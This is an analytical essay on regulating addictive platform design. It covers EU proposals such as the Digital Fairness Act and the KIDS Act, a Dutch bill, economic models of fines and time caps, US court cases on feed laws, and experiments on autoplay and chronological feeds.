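Article 29 forbids undermining compliance with the digital chapter, so it covers companies that comply in name only. A company might put the autoplay switch six menus deep, turn autoplay back on after each update, or restore it after 30 days, as YouTube did with its short videos when users hid them. Without Article 29, the company could say that it had provided a switch and that the law didn't mention menus or updates. The blacklist would also help, since it covers repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, such as a weekly message asking whether they want autoplay back.

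Article 29's ban on circumvention probably wouldn't cover offsetting redesign, such as when a company provides a genuine off switch for one feature and then sends more notifications. If Article 17 is broad enough to cover the notifications, they would need their own off switch, but that requirement would come from Article 17, not Article 29.

Lawmakers could also forbid companies from replacing a restricted feature with anything of similar effect. A regulator might then compare a company's test results for autoplay and for its replacement. But if "effect" meant time spent, the rule would also forbid a company from commissioning a better drama series in the year it gave up autoplay. To avoid that, the rule would have to refer to compulsive or regretted use, and the regulator would still have to measure users' experience as well as the time they spend.

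Enforcement may matter as much as the Act's wording. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) judged in *Digitalregeln* that the Act could combine consumer protection, competition and legal certainty if authorities enforced it consistently.

### Who has to turn the feature off

EDRi mainly objects that the proposal leaves users to protect themselves. EDRi had asked for a ban on exploitative features in *A fair digital future at risk* (2025), and it called for fairness "by design and by default" in *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (2026). Domínguez de Olazábal argues that Article 17 lets companies keep designing, testing and profiting from addictive features as long as they provide a way out.

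Whether autoplay is on or off by default could make a large difference. As an invented example, suppose that people watch for 100 minutes a day with autoplay and 70 without it, and that one person in ten ever changes the setting. Average viewing falls to 97 minutes if autoplay starts on and to 73 if it starts off, a reduction nine times as large. The few who use an off switch may be the people who most want to stop, but people with a compulsive habit may find it hardest to change the setting and leave it changed.

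The Commission considered requiring companies to disable attention-maximising features by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that its impact assessment rejected the option partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. The concern about business models suggests that officials expected the default to reduce engagement by enough to matter. That is an odd reason to reject a rule against excessive engagement, though not an absurd one, since a rule can do users and companies more harm than good. The Commission had taken a firmer position in a Digital Services Act case against Meta. In July, it urged the company to disable infinite scroll and autoplay by default, according to iClarified's *EU Issues Preliminary Findings Against Meta* (2026).

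Domínguez de Olazábal also cites the Commission's public consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. This is weak evidence of public opinion because it excludes respondents who opposed action, and people who answer consultations are seldom typical of the public.

The impact assessment estimated the benefit of the proposed measures at €13.7 billion a year, including the value of lost time. 张 reports that compliance would cost companies €678 million a year, about a twentieth as much. The benefit estimate covers the whole package, including rules on subscriptions and pricing, so it doesn't show the expected benefit of the off switch alone.

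Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, the pop-up requests for consent to online tracking. Companies made this legal protection tedious to use, and people's annoyance then became an argument for weakening the law. She also warns that a company accused of manipulation might point to its off switch as a defence. The text could rule out that defence by stating that providing a switch does not make an otherwise unfair design lawful.

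### The Dutch bill

A Dutch bill goes further than the Commission's proposal. Euronews' *Dutch MP proposes law banning 'harmful addictive design features'* (2026) reported on 2 November that MP Barbara Kathmann had proposed a law to ban endless scrolling, autoplay and manipulative algorithms. It would apply to all online services, including social media, games, dating apps and streaming platforms. Users would not have to turn these features off themselves, and the same rule would apply if they switched to another kind of app.

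The bill also combines a ban on specific features with a broader rule against manipulative algorithms. An inspector can check for autoplay in a minute, but experts and courts would have to decide whether an algorithm is manipulative, so that part would work like a general clause. The autoplay ban is itself too broad for some uses. Autoplay between episodes of a series someone has chosen to watch is milder than autoplay between strangers' clips, and banning both would annoy many people who have no complaint.

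EU law may be a bigger obstacle. The 2005 directive is a "maximum harmonisation" law, so member states generally may not set stricter rules on the matters it covers. The Digital Fairness Act would replace national versions with one text. If it required only an off switch for autoplay, a Dutch ban on autoplay could be challenged. The Dutch bill may matter more for the pressure it puts on the European negotiations than as law.

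### Whether a fine can do the work of a ban

A government could also leave infinite scroll legal and charge companies for using it. *Why Efficient Reforms Fail* argues formally against relying on such a charge. In its model, two companies each choose between a harmful feature and a safer design. In a worked example, each earns 6 if both keep the harmful feature and 7 if both use the safer design. If they differ, the company with the safer design earns 2 and the other earns 1. Switching costs 1.5, so a company that switches alone ends up with 0.5 instead of 6, and neither wants to go first.

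The model also assumes that companies choose imperfectly. They usually pick the option that pays more, but they sometimes pick the other, and they do so less often as the gap widens. Let *p* be the probability that a company keeps the harmful feature and *t* the fine for keeping it. In the worked example,

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(4.5 − 10*p* + *t*)).

The exponent is the advantage of switching, and it contains *p* because that advantage depends on what the rival is likely to do. The right-hand side stays above zero however large the fine, so there is always some chance that a company will use the feature. A ban removes the option and sets *p* to zero.

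The result follows almost entirely from the assumption about imperfect choice. A company that always took the better-paying option would drop the feature at any fine above 5.5, even if its rival kept it. With imperfect choice, a much smaller fine brings *p* very close to zero. In a market where nearly everyone uses the feature, solving the equation gives a *p* of 99.6% with no fine and about 95% with a fine of 2. At a fine of 2.4, widespread use can no longer sustain itself. Each company expects its rival to drop the feature, which makes dropping it more attractive, and *p* falls to about 0.1%. The paper reports a gentler decline, from 78% to 22% as the fine rises from 0 to 1, but those figures do not solve its equation.

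The model also favors bans by assuming that every company obeys them. A real ban relies on penalties such as the 6% fine, and a company that sometimes chooses badly under a charge might also sometimes break the law. The practical advantage of a ban is that a regulator can order a company that breaks it to stop, and punish it again if it doesn't, whereas a company that pays a charge has complied with the law.

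The payoffs also leave out an important kind of competition. With these payoffs, a company that keeps the harmful feature after its rival has dropped it earns only 1, so it has a strong incentive to drop the feature too. In a real market for attention, the last app with infinite scroll might gain users from the others. A fine would then have to exceed what those users were worth, while a ban that applied to every company at once would stop any of them from gaining users this way. This is a better argument for bans than the one about reaching exactly zero.

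Finally, the model contains only two designs. Removing the harmful one leaves only the safer one, so a company in the model cannot replace autoplay with mixtapes.

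## The case for limiting who may use a product and for how long

A one-hour daily limit would stop the mixtape after an hour, even if nobody had thought of mixtapes when the law passed. The limit applies however the product is designed, so it also covers improvements to a recommender system, which are hard to regulate by listing features.

A limit also makes new features less valuable to the company. If the law capped engagement at 6 instead of banning autoplay, the earlier company whose autoplay and notifications are substitutes would set both features at 3 and earn 45. Adding a third feature would lower its costs but leave engagement at 6, so its profit would rise by only 3, compared with 12 under the ban. The company would also prefer the cap to the ban, which lowers engagement to the same level but leaves the company a profit of only 36.

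### How a cap can change the product

A time cap can also give companies less reason to make the permitted time absorbing. Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, show this with a model of platforms competing for a user's time. Each platform first chooses how addictive to make its service. The user sees these choices, decides which platforms to join, and divides her time among them.

In the model, making a service more addictive lowers its overall value to a user but increases what she gains from each further minute once she has joined. For example, she might prefer a game without daily tasks, but want to finish them once she is playing. Joining is free and the platform earns more the longer she stays, so it keeps raising addictiveness until she is barely willing to join.

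Ichihashi and Kim draw their graphs from one simple pair of functions. With time rescaled to give round numbers, *t* hours on a platform with addictiveness *d* are worth

1 − 2^(−(*t* − *d*))

to the user, and each hour costs her about 0.35 in other things she could have done. Addictiveness is itself a length of time here, because she has to spend *d* hours on the service before it is worth anything to her.

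Suppose there are two apps. If neither were addictive, she would spend an hour on each and come out 0.31 ahead. She would stop there because another minute on either app would be worth less than what she gave up for it. But each company earns more by raising *d* to 27 minutes. She then spends almost an hour and a half on each and ends up no better off than if she had joined neither.

| Rule | Addictiveness of each app | Time on both apps | Her net benefit |
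|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 27 minutes | 2 h 53 min | 0 |
| One hour in total | 8 minutes | 1 h | 0.11 |
| One hour on each app | 0 | 2 h | 0.31 |

With a limit of one hour in total, she would quit both apps if their designs stayed the same, because even the best use of her hour would leave her 0.03 worse off than using neither. The companies have to make their apps less addictive to keep her. They stop at 8 minutes because each can still win time from the other by being a little harder to put down. If either app were more addictive than that, she would drop it and spend the whole hour on the other.

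With a one-hour limit on each app, companies can't gain more of a user's time by making their apps more addictive, because the user would spend the full hour on a non-addictive app anyway. Addictiveness then falls to zero, assuming that companies don't make their apps worse when they gain nothing from it.

In general, if there is only one platform, the right cap produces the best outcome for the user. If there are several, no cap on total time brings addictiveness to zero, but some cap will still reduce it and benefit her, provided that she had time to spare before the cap. Ichihashi and Kim don't claim that every cap helps. In the example, the best limit on total time is about 47 minutes, and a limit of 15 minutes would leave her with a benefit of only 0.07.

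The model also gives reason to doubt that competition will make platforms safer. If the user has only an hour to spend and there is one app, its owner has no reason to make it addictive, and her benefit is 0.15. Adding a competitor raises addictiveness to 8 minutes and lowers her benefit to 0.11. When she has plenty of time, competition can help her, because a company that makes its app too addictive may lose her to another app.

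People can't get the same benefit by limiting themselves. In Ichihashi and Kim's model of a large population, each person may cap her own use, but nobody does, because one person's cap doesn't change how companies design their apps. Real people do set limits, often because they expect to give in to temptation later. But their limits don't change the design either, which is a good argument for a legal limit over a screen-time setting.

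The model applies less clearly to children. As Ichihashi and Kim acknowledge, it suits a user who knows she is susceptible and can stay away. It also leaves out the pull of having friends on the same network. A 13-year-old whose whole class uses an app can't credibly threaten to leave, and under a cap on total time, only that threat restrains the companies. A cap on each app doesn't depend on the threat, but it must be no longer than the time she would spend on a non-addictive version. If she would spend 20 minutes on that version and the cap is 60, the company still profits from getting her to stay for the full 60.

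### The EU KIDS Act

The European Commission proposed both age and time limits in the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Children under 13 could not have their own accounts on social networks or video-sharing platforms. They could use only child-friendly video services, through an account that a parent controls, for a total of one hour a day (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*). A parent or guardian could set up a "mini account" for a child of 13 or 14, with a limited number of contacts and a cap of one hour a day.

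Under the EU's planned KIDS Act, teenagers could open their own accounts from 15 without a parent's permission. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that the Act's design rules would protect them until they turned 18. Platforms would have to check the ages of existing users within six months of the rules taking effect, unless they could already tell with high confidence that a user was an adult. Reuters' *Factbox-What is in the EU's planned KIDS Act?* (2026) reports that platforms would have to disable the accounts of children under 15 and of people whose age they couldn't establish.

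An hour a day would be a large cut. An expert report for the EU put the average European child's social media use at four to six hours a day, according to SiliconANGLE, a technology news site. But the size of the cut depends on whether the hour applies to each service or to all of them together, and press reports on mini accounts suggest different answers. *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026) describes a duty on services to cap screen time at an hour, which suggests a separate hour for each. Reuters describes a daily limit of up to an hour of social media and video platforms, which sounds like a total.

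If each service has its own one-hour daily limit, a child who spends five hours a day spread evenly over five apps could carry on as before. A one-hour limit on her total use would cut it by four hours, but someone would have to add up her minutes across companies that can't see each other's records. Her phone or a parent could do this. Separate caps work better in the model because they remove the competition between apps, but the model has only two apps and a user who wants only an hour on each.

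The Act is still a proposal. Meineck (2026), in *Irland will Sperrstunde im Netz einführen*, reported that the European Parliament and the Council were both working on their positions on 4 December. Ireland, which holds the Council's presidency, has circulated a first set of amendments. One would close social media and video platforms for at least eight consecutive hours every night to anyone who hasn't proved they are over 18. The Commission's text required providers to take account of night-time but didn't explicitly bar minors from access.

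Another Irish amendment would require social media and video platforms with recommender systems to evaluate how their measures affect young people's safety and mental health. They would have to use anonymised data and could not build profiles of users' behaviour. This could produce some of the evidence missing from the debate over usage limits, although the companies would be evaluating themselves.

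The Irish draft barely touches the most disputed parts, including the age threshold and the mini accounts. Some member states oppose a threshold of 15, and the European Parliament called for 16 in a November 2025 resolution, described in its *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*.

### Objections to usage limits

France's Constitutional Council accepted two of the main objections on 14 August, when it struck down a national ban on social media for under-15s. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, it held that the ban restricted freedom of expression disproportionately and that the legislature hadn't provided enough privacy safeguards for the age checks the ban would require. The Commission's proposal is milder for 13- and 14-year-olds, who could still use social media through a mini account, but it raises the same two problems.

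A time cap limits use that people value as well as compulsive use. Ichihashi and Kim's model can't show one person losing while others gain, because it contains a single typical user. Suppose we add a housebound girl to the example with two apps. She has the same tastes as the typical user but so little else to do that she gives up only 0.1 by spending an hour online. Without a cap, she spends more than three hours on each app, and her net benefit is 1.06 even with the more addictive designs. With a cap of one hour in total, the apps improve but her net benefit falls to 0.35.

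Supporters of caps can reply that people give up their least valuable minutes first, and people who plan their hour probably do. But a boy who opens an app to answer a friend and gets caught in the feed may use up his hour before he replies. Lawmakers could reduce this loss by exempting private messages, though companies would then have a reason to move more of the product into messages.

Age limits also require companies to find out how old people are. In LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, Agustín Reyna of the European Consumer Organisation says that age verification is "not a silver bullet" and would raise serious privacy concerns. The technology lobby group CCIA Europe warns in the same article that data linking children to their guardians would attract criminals. Meineck adds that age checks can exclude people and create obstacles for adults. Mini accounts would also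 require adults to prove digitally that they have custody of the child, and no system for this exists yet.

The Commission wants certified services that are independent of the platforms to verify age, including a planned European digital identity wallet. Platforms would then not need to collect identity documents themselves. This reduces the privacy risk but does not help a parent who lacks the right documents.

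Independent checks would also make it harder for companies to comply in name only. A company that can't avoid a cap by redesigning its product can still be careless about whom the cap covers. For example, it could estimate ages from selfies with leniently set software and keep many of its 12-year-old users while claiming to have checked them. The Act would put the burden of proof on platforms and allow fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue. Even a strict system would miss some children, because they can get around the checks without a company's help, as many have in Australia.

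Adults get much less from these limits, although they lose sleep to feeds too. A company could run a gentler version of its app for children and leave the adult version as it was, and nothing in the model would push it to improve the adult version. The Act does protect some adults by accident. Galissaire notes that its design rules apply unless the provider has established that a user is over 18, so an adult whose age the company didn't know would get the protected version. Under the Irish amendment, an adult who wanted a curfew could get one by declining to prove her age. But companies can often tell that someone is an adult, and they would have good reason to find out. A legislature could cap adults' time directly, but the case for overriding their choices is much weaker than it is for a 13-year-old.

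Companies may also make the permitted hour more intense. In the model, this keeps addictiveness above zero under a cap on total time, though it still falls from 27 minutes to 8. The KIDS Act therefore combines its time limits with rules on design. According to Galissaire, Article 9 forbids social media and video platforms from using designs intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. Its examples include autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, rewards for posting, and features that take benefits away from users who don't come back regularly. These rules have the weaknesses of any list or general clause, but the cap limits the damage when they fail, because a company that found a lawful replacement for autoplay still couldn't use it to keep a 13-year-old for a second hour.

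The company could also show more advertisements within the hour, a possibility the model leaves out by tying income to time. The Act addresses this indirectly through a ban on personalised advertising to minors, which Reuters lists among its provisions. Advertisers generally pay more for targeted views, so each minute a child spends on the product would probably earn the company less.

The cap doesn't control what a child does after the hour ends. The Act's access rules cover social networks and video-sharing platforms, while online games and AI chatbots are subject only to its design rules. A company that owned both a video app and a game could end the hour with an invitation to play the game. Article 9 wouldn't prevent this if the game had no compulsive features, and the child might be better off playing it. But if the game was as hard to stop using as the video app, the cap would have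 shifted her time to the game without reducing the harm. Extending the cap to games would prevent this shift but would also limit more of the time that children value, such as an evening spent building something with friends.

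## The case against regulating engagement

Several objections to these laws would apply even if every company and user obeyed them. For example, a time cap could end an evening of building with friends while working exactly as the law required. Better drafting or stricter enforcement can sometimes satisfy critics who predict evasion, but not those who think that the engagement is good for people, that it has causes outside the product, or that the state has no right to restrict it.

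### Features that people value

The law professor Jane Bambauer argues that the features lawmakers call addictive are largely what makes a feed good. There is far more to watch than anyone could look through, and a personalised feed saves attention by finding what each person wants. In *Is Internet Content Too Engaging?* (Bambauer, 2025), she attributes TikTok's rise to a better algorithm, not to more users or videos. She also cites an experiment in which Meta gave several thousand people chronological feeds, and they got bored and used its apps less.

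A video app can keep people watching longer by recommending better cookery videos or by hiding the clock. Figures for time spent don't show which change was responsible, so a regulator who wanted to stop only changes like hiding the clock would have to judge why people stayed. Bambauer doubts that governments should make such judgements. She points out that penny dreadfuls, comic books, radio and television each caused a panic about young people, and thinks none did the harm critics predicted.

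Supporters of regulation can reply that good and bad engagement are hard but not impossible to separate. The smartphone study described earlier found that people more often regretted staying when an app had pushed content at them. Some designs are also easy to judge, such as TikTok's five-step logout, which few people can value. Disputed features such as autoplay can be off by default, which lets people who like them turn them back on, although some who would enjoy them will never find the setting.

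This reply is weakest for recommender systems, because the same software that finds the cookery videos may also keep someone up until two in the morning, and a regulator can't remove one effect and keep the other.

Bambauer also warns that limits on engagement would protect the largest companies from competition. A new social network can't offer a user her friends' posts, but it can offer better recommendations, so a ban on personalised feeds could hurt it more than it would hurt Facebook. But Ichihashi and Kim's model suggests that some of this competition makes products more addictive, and losing that part would do little harm. Rules that cover only minors would also leave a new company free to compete for adults.

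### Causes outside the product

Someone who scrolls because she is lonely will still be lonely after the app drops autoplay. In *Social Media Addiction, Behaviourism, and the Limits of the Digital Services Act*, Mbioh (2025) argues that EU law treats users too much like Pavlov's dogs, as if features such as infinite scroll caused addiction by themselves. Mbioh cites research linking compulsive use to anxiety, depression, low self-esteem and isolation, and argues that some people use social media to cope with these problems. Mbioh therefore puts more hope in mental health care, youth services and more secure housing and work than in redesigned apps.

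This objection doesn't depend on evasion. A company could remove every feature on a regulator's list, and the lonely user might go on scrolling.

The best reply starts from Mbioh's own description of engagement features as "risk multipliers" that interact with a person's vulnerability. Suppose that without addictive design, 10% of lonely teenagers and 2% of other teenagers would use an app compulsively, and that addictive design doubles both rates. Removing it would prevent 10 cases per hundred lonely teenagers and 2 per hundred others. The most vulnerable would benefit most, even though design was not the only cause.

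If loneliness leads to compulsive use regardless of design, removing features would do little for lonely users. The finding that lonely people use social media more compulsively doesn't show whether design also matters, because we would expect it either way. To find out, researchers would need to change the design and compare the effect on lonely and less lonely users. In any case, a government can fund counselling and regulate autoplay at the same time. Mbioh supports doing both, with attention-seeking features off by default.

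### Less safe services and existing protections

Other critics expect evasion by users. In *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, Busch, Fletcher and Ledger (2026) warn that overly intrusive rules could push vulnerable people to get around them or move to less safe, unregulated services. They wrote the report for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank. The project's supporters included TikTok, Snapchat and Apple, which are members of the think tank.

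Whether displacement makes a rule harmful depends on how many hours move and how much worse the new service is. If an hour on the new service does three times as much harm, the rule does more harm than good once over a third of the hours it removes move there. The kind of rule matters too. A 14-year-old locked out of an app has to go elsewhere to keep scrolling, but one who only loses autoplay can stay. Busch, Fletcher and Ledger's warning is a reason to regulate carefully rather than not at all. They recommend safer default settings, especially for minors, and outright prohibitions for certain users only in extreme cases.

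Companies and their allies also argue that families already have the tools they need. Many phones and apps let people limit their own or their children's use. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, responded to New York's new rules by saying the state "doesn't need to replace parents". In *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime*, it called for more resources for law enforcement instead. Defenders of existing law could add that it has already produced results. The Los Angeles jury applied ordinary negligence law to Meta and YouTube, and the European Commission is pursuing Meta under the Digital Services Act.

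An optional time limit, however, doesn't help people who don't use it, and in Ichihashi and Kim's model it gives companies no reason to change the product. How well real controls work has to be tested, but a company that earns more when people stay longer has little incentive to make them effective. Mbioh points out that if features condition people so strongly that they can't stop, many of them won't manage to use an off switch either.

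Existing European law may also be weaker than it looks. Mbioh reads the Digital Services Act as favouring user controls over feature bans because, under its preamble, regulators should avoid unnecessary restrictions on how people use a service. But the Commission evidently thinks it can go further, given the defaults it has urged Meta to adopt.

### Whether ranking posts is speech

In the United States, a court can block a law on free-speech grounds before anyone knows whether it works. The First Amendment protects a newspaper editor's choice of what to put on the front page. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to platforms that select and order other people's posts. Meta (2025) relied on that decision when it sued California, arguing that its feeds all reflect its "expressive choices". On this view, the First Amendment prevents the state from making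 a feed less engaging, just as it prevents the state from rearranging a front page.

In *Moody*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, placed algorithms on a spectrum. One that carries out human editors' directions is likely to be expressive, but one that only gives people what their past behaviour suggests they want probably isn't.

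Users may have a separate claim. Bambauer argues that people have a right to receive speech and need personalised feeds to exercise it when there is so much to choose from. *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) summarises a brief in California's case, in which three nonprofits, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argue that the law violates teenagers' rights as well as the companies'.

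If a court decides that a law restricts speech, the state has to justify it. A law that restricts speech because of its content faces strict scrutiny, under which the state must use the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, under which the law must fit the harm reasonably closely but doesn't have to be the least restrictive option.

Even under intermediate scrutiny, the state has to show that the harm is real. Bambauer thinks the evidence on social media and mental health falls short. Many studies find that heavy users have worse mental health, but don't show which causes the other. She also questions the meaning of a sharp rise in American girls' emergency visits with self-harm diagnoses. In New Jersey, visits mainly for self-harm stayed fairly flat, while doctors increasingly recorded suicidal thoughts as a secondary diagnosis.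 The Los Angeles verdict came after her article, but a finding about one woman doesn't establish how often social media harms teenagers.

Supporters of regulation reply that a company isn't expressing anything when it chooses posts to maximise the time users spend on its product. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that backed California in court, calls the decision to add such features "content-agnostic". An engagement-maximising system would promote calculus lessons as readily as cat videos if both kept people watching for the same amount of time. Supporters can also point out that teenagers can still search for posts and follow accounts that interest them, and that parents can consent to the personalised feed.

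### California, New York and Virginia

California's addictive feeds law, SB 976, requires companies to get a parent's consent before they base a feed on information about a user they know is a minor, or about that user's device. Companies must also let parents limit time on such feeds, with a default limit of one hour a day. Other provisions would hide like counts, make minors' accounts private and restrict notifications at certain hours.

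The courts have judged these provisions separately. In 2024, the federal trial judge, Edward Davila, blocked the notification limits and a duty to report how many minors used each service. California didn't appeal those points. The Ninth Circuit then blocked the ban on showing like counts. It applied strict scrutiny because a like count conveys particular information, and it ruled against the ban because California could have encouraged voluntary filters instead. The court applied only intermediate scrutiny to the private-account rule because that rule applies whatever a teenager posts. It let the rule stand, finding it narrowly tailored to protecting minors' mental health.

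The court blocked the narrow ban on displaying a number but left the much broader rule on feed ranking in force. NetChoice couldn't challenge the feed rule on behalf of its members because the outcome depended on how each company's algorithm worked.

Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own cases and described their algorithms. Davila refused to block the feed rule on 5 August 2026. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026), he called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". The companies argued that employees design the systems and chose engagement as their goal, but he did not think this made the feeds expressive. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he contrasted the feeds with content moderation. He reasoned that removing posts that promote self-harm expresses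 a value judgement, while promoting cat videos because someone will probably watch them does not.

That reasoning answers the companies' claim better than the users'. A feed that mirrors a user's interests can be useful to that user, and *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* (Calvert, 2026) criticises the ruling for making it harder for minors to find lawful content they enjoy. Davila also considered users' right to receive information but declined to block the law.

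The ruling could also encourage a new kind of redesign, in which a company has editors promote documentaries and demote dangerous stunts, then argues that its feed now expresses their judgement. This might improve the feed, or it might leave it nearly unchanged but with a stronger claim to constitutional protection.

Later in August, Davila refused to suspend the feed rule during the companies' appeal because they hadn't shown that complying would do them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). The companies then asked the Ninth Circuit to block the rule. Meta told the court that without quick relief it would have to "fundamentally transform its services", according to MediaPost's *Platforms Petition Court To Block Kids Recommendation Restrictions* (2026). Companies have reason to exaggerate in such requests, but Meta's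 statement suggests it didn't expect to get around the rule easily. From 1 January 2027, companies must apply the restrictions to everyone they haven't reasonably determined to be an adult.

New York's SAFE for Kids Act resembles California's feed rule. From 25 January 2027, large platforms must establish that a user is at least 18 or get a parent's consent before providing a personalised feed. They will need separate parental consent to notify minors about those feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. Feeds from accounts the user follows may be exempt. NetChoice sued on 23 November to block enforcement, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026). In the case, which is pending, NetChoice objects to state interference in how platforms arrange speech and to making adults prove their age to keep their current feeds. The rules are meant to reduce that burden by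 requiring companies to offer an age check that doesn't involve government identification.

Virginia went further and limited under-16s to one hour a day on each social media platform unless a parent agreed to more. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. NetChoice challenged it under the First Amendment, arguing that the limit cuts minors off from speaking and reading on many websites. A federal judge blocked the law on 27 February, concluding that NetChoice would probably win, according to *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit* (Kalau, 2026). On 24 August, a divided panel of the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Virginia, refused to let the state enforce the law during its appeal, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* (2026). At a hearing on 28 October, one judge saw a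 "big brother atmosphere" in the law and suggested he would keep the block in place, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits*.

Virginia can't easily use the mirror argument, because its limit covers everything a teenager does on the platform. After an hour, she can't post a poem or read one by someone she follows, whereas California's default hour applies only to the personalised feed. This makes Virginia's law harder to defend, but other appeals courts have accepted broad limits on access. In June, the Sixth Circuit allowed Ohio to require parental consent before under-16s use social media, according to *US court rules Ohio can restrict children’s use of social media* (Stan, 2026). In October, the Eleventh Circuit rejected NetChoice's challenge to Georgia's restrictions on under-16s, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's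 Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026). A ruling against Virginia would deepen the disagreement among appeals courts and make the Supreme Court more likely to step in. Virginia's limit was in force for only eight weeks, so researchers had little chance to find out whether it worked.

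## How much use depends on the features that rules name

Critics and supporters of these laws also disagree about how much less people use a product when it loses one feature, which experiments can measure. Banning autoplay would achieve little if it adds only a minute to someone's evening, which the company could easily replace, but a ban could matter a good deal if it adds twenty. Experiments so far suggest that ranked feeds have large effects on use and that autoplay probably does too, but they provide less evidence on whether people wanted to spend that extra time.

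### Autoplay on Netflix

*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) tested something close to a feature ban. In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited 76 regular Netflix viewers in the United States and had half of them turn autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. A browser extension checked the setting. Participants then requested their viewing records from Netflix and gave them to the researchers. In the six months before the study, they had watched about 50 minutes a day, in sessions of about 56 minutes.

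People without autoplay watched 21 fewer minutes a day than the control group, after adjusting for earlier habits. That figure is probably too high. Viewing rose in both groups during the study, so the control group must have added more than 21 minutes a day, over 40% of the average baseline, even though its product did not change. The researchers suggest that people watched more because they knew they were in a study about Netflix, but the increase seems too large for that to be the full explanation. With only 38 people in each group, chance may explain part of the difference.

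The result for session length is more convincing. The control group's sessions stayed about as long as before, while sessions without autoplay became shorter. The difference was 17.6 minutes, nearly a third of a normal session. People also took 24 seconds longer between one programme and the next, which gave them a moment to decide whether to go on. Nobody may have been watching during some of the lost minutes, since several participants used Netflix to fall asleep and the records can't show whether anyone was awake.

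Turning off autoplay on Netflix had no detectable effect on how soon people came back, so autoplay seems to lengthen visits without prompting them. The result may not carry over to social media. Netflix's autoplay mostly starts the next episode of a series, whereas Chen and colleagues found that on most large platforms with video, clips start playing as soon as they scroll into view.

### Ranked feeds on social media

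The evidence on ranking is stronger. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. Their time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024).

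The volunteers were unusually heavy users. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that those who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. People with chronological feeds also saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms and less uncivil content on Facebook, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change.

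Short trials may miss much of the effect. When Facebook tested a partly chronological feed in 2018, time spent had fallen by only 3% after ten days but was still falling when the test ended. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed from 2016 onwards for comparison. According to a 2022 paper, they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

A later experiment on X (formerly Twitter) complicates this. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active users to the chronological or ranked feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one engaged more, but switching the other way had no comparable effect, possibly because people had already followed accounts the ranked feed had shown them, so their chronological feed still reflected some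 of its recommendations. If so, a ban on ranked feeds would reduce engagement less among existing users than among people who joined afterwards.

Other experiments give some idea of how hard the lost time would be to replace. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) found that improvements to Netflix's recommender system raised viewing hours by 0.37%. A company that had lost 20% of its users' time would need about 60 gains of that size to win it back. Younger products may have more room to improve. Meta achieved a 10% gain on Threads in one quarter, and a company that kept up that pace could recover the 20% in less than a year. But it would presumably have made many of those improvements without the ban, and only the extra ones would count as offsetting redesign. A ban on ranked feeds would also rule out most improvements of this kind.

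### Minutes people would rather not have spent

A fall in time spent doesn't show whether engagement is good for people. Bambauer could say that the chronological feed was duller, while supporters of regulation could say that it helped people stop when they wanted to. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) suggest a way to tell these explanations apart. They call a feature addictive if people choosing in advance would rather not have it, even though they use it in the moment, and merely engaging if it makes people want to allow themselves more time.

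By that test, Netflix's autoplay is addictive for some viewers and a convenience for others. Before the experiment, 95% of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix. Afterwards, about a third of those who had turned autoplay off planned to leave it off, while about half planned to turn it back on, including one who didn't want to get out of bed to look for the remote. They answered without knowing how much their viewing had changed, and some might have chosen differently if they had known.

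Allcott and his co-authors measured unwanted use more directly in a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. An app on participants' phones recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. It also let some participants set daily limits for each app, starting the next day. Although nobody paid them to do so, 89% of this group set limits, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks, which suggests they didn't want all the time they were spending.

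The researchers also paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, these people still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that use is partly habit. If a rule reduces use for a few months, the company may then have to win back people who have got used to doing something else.

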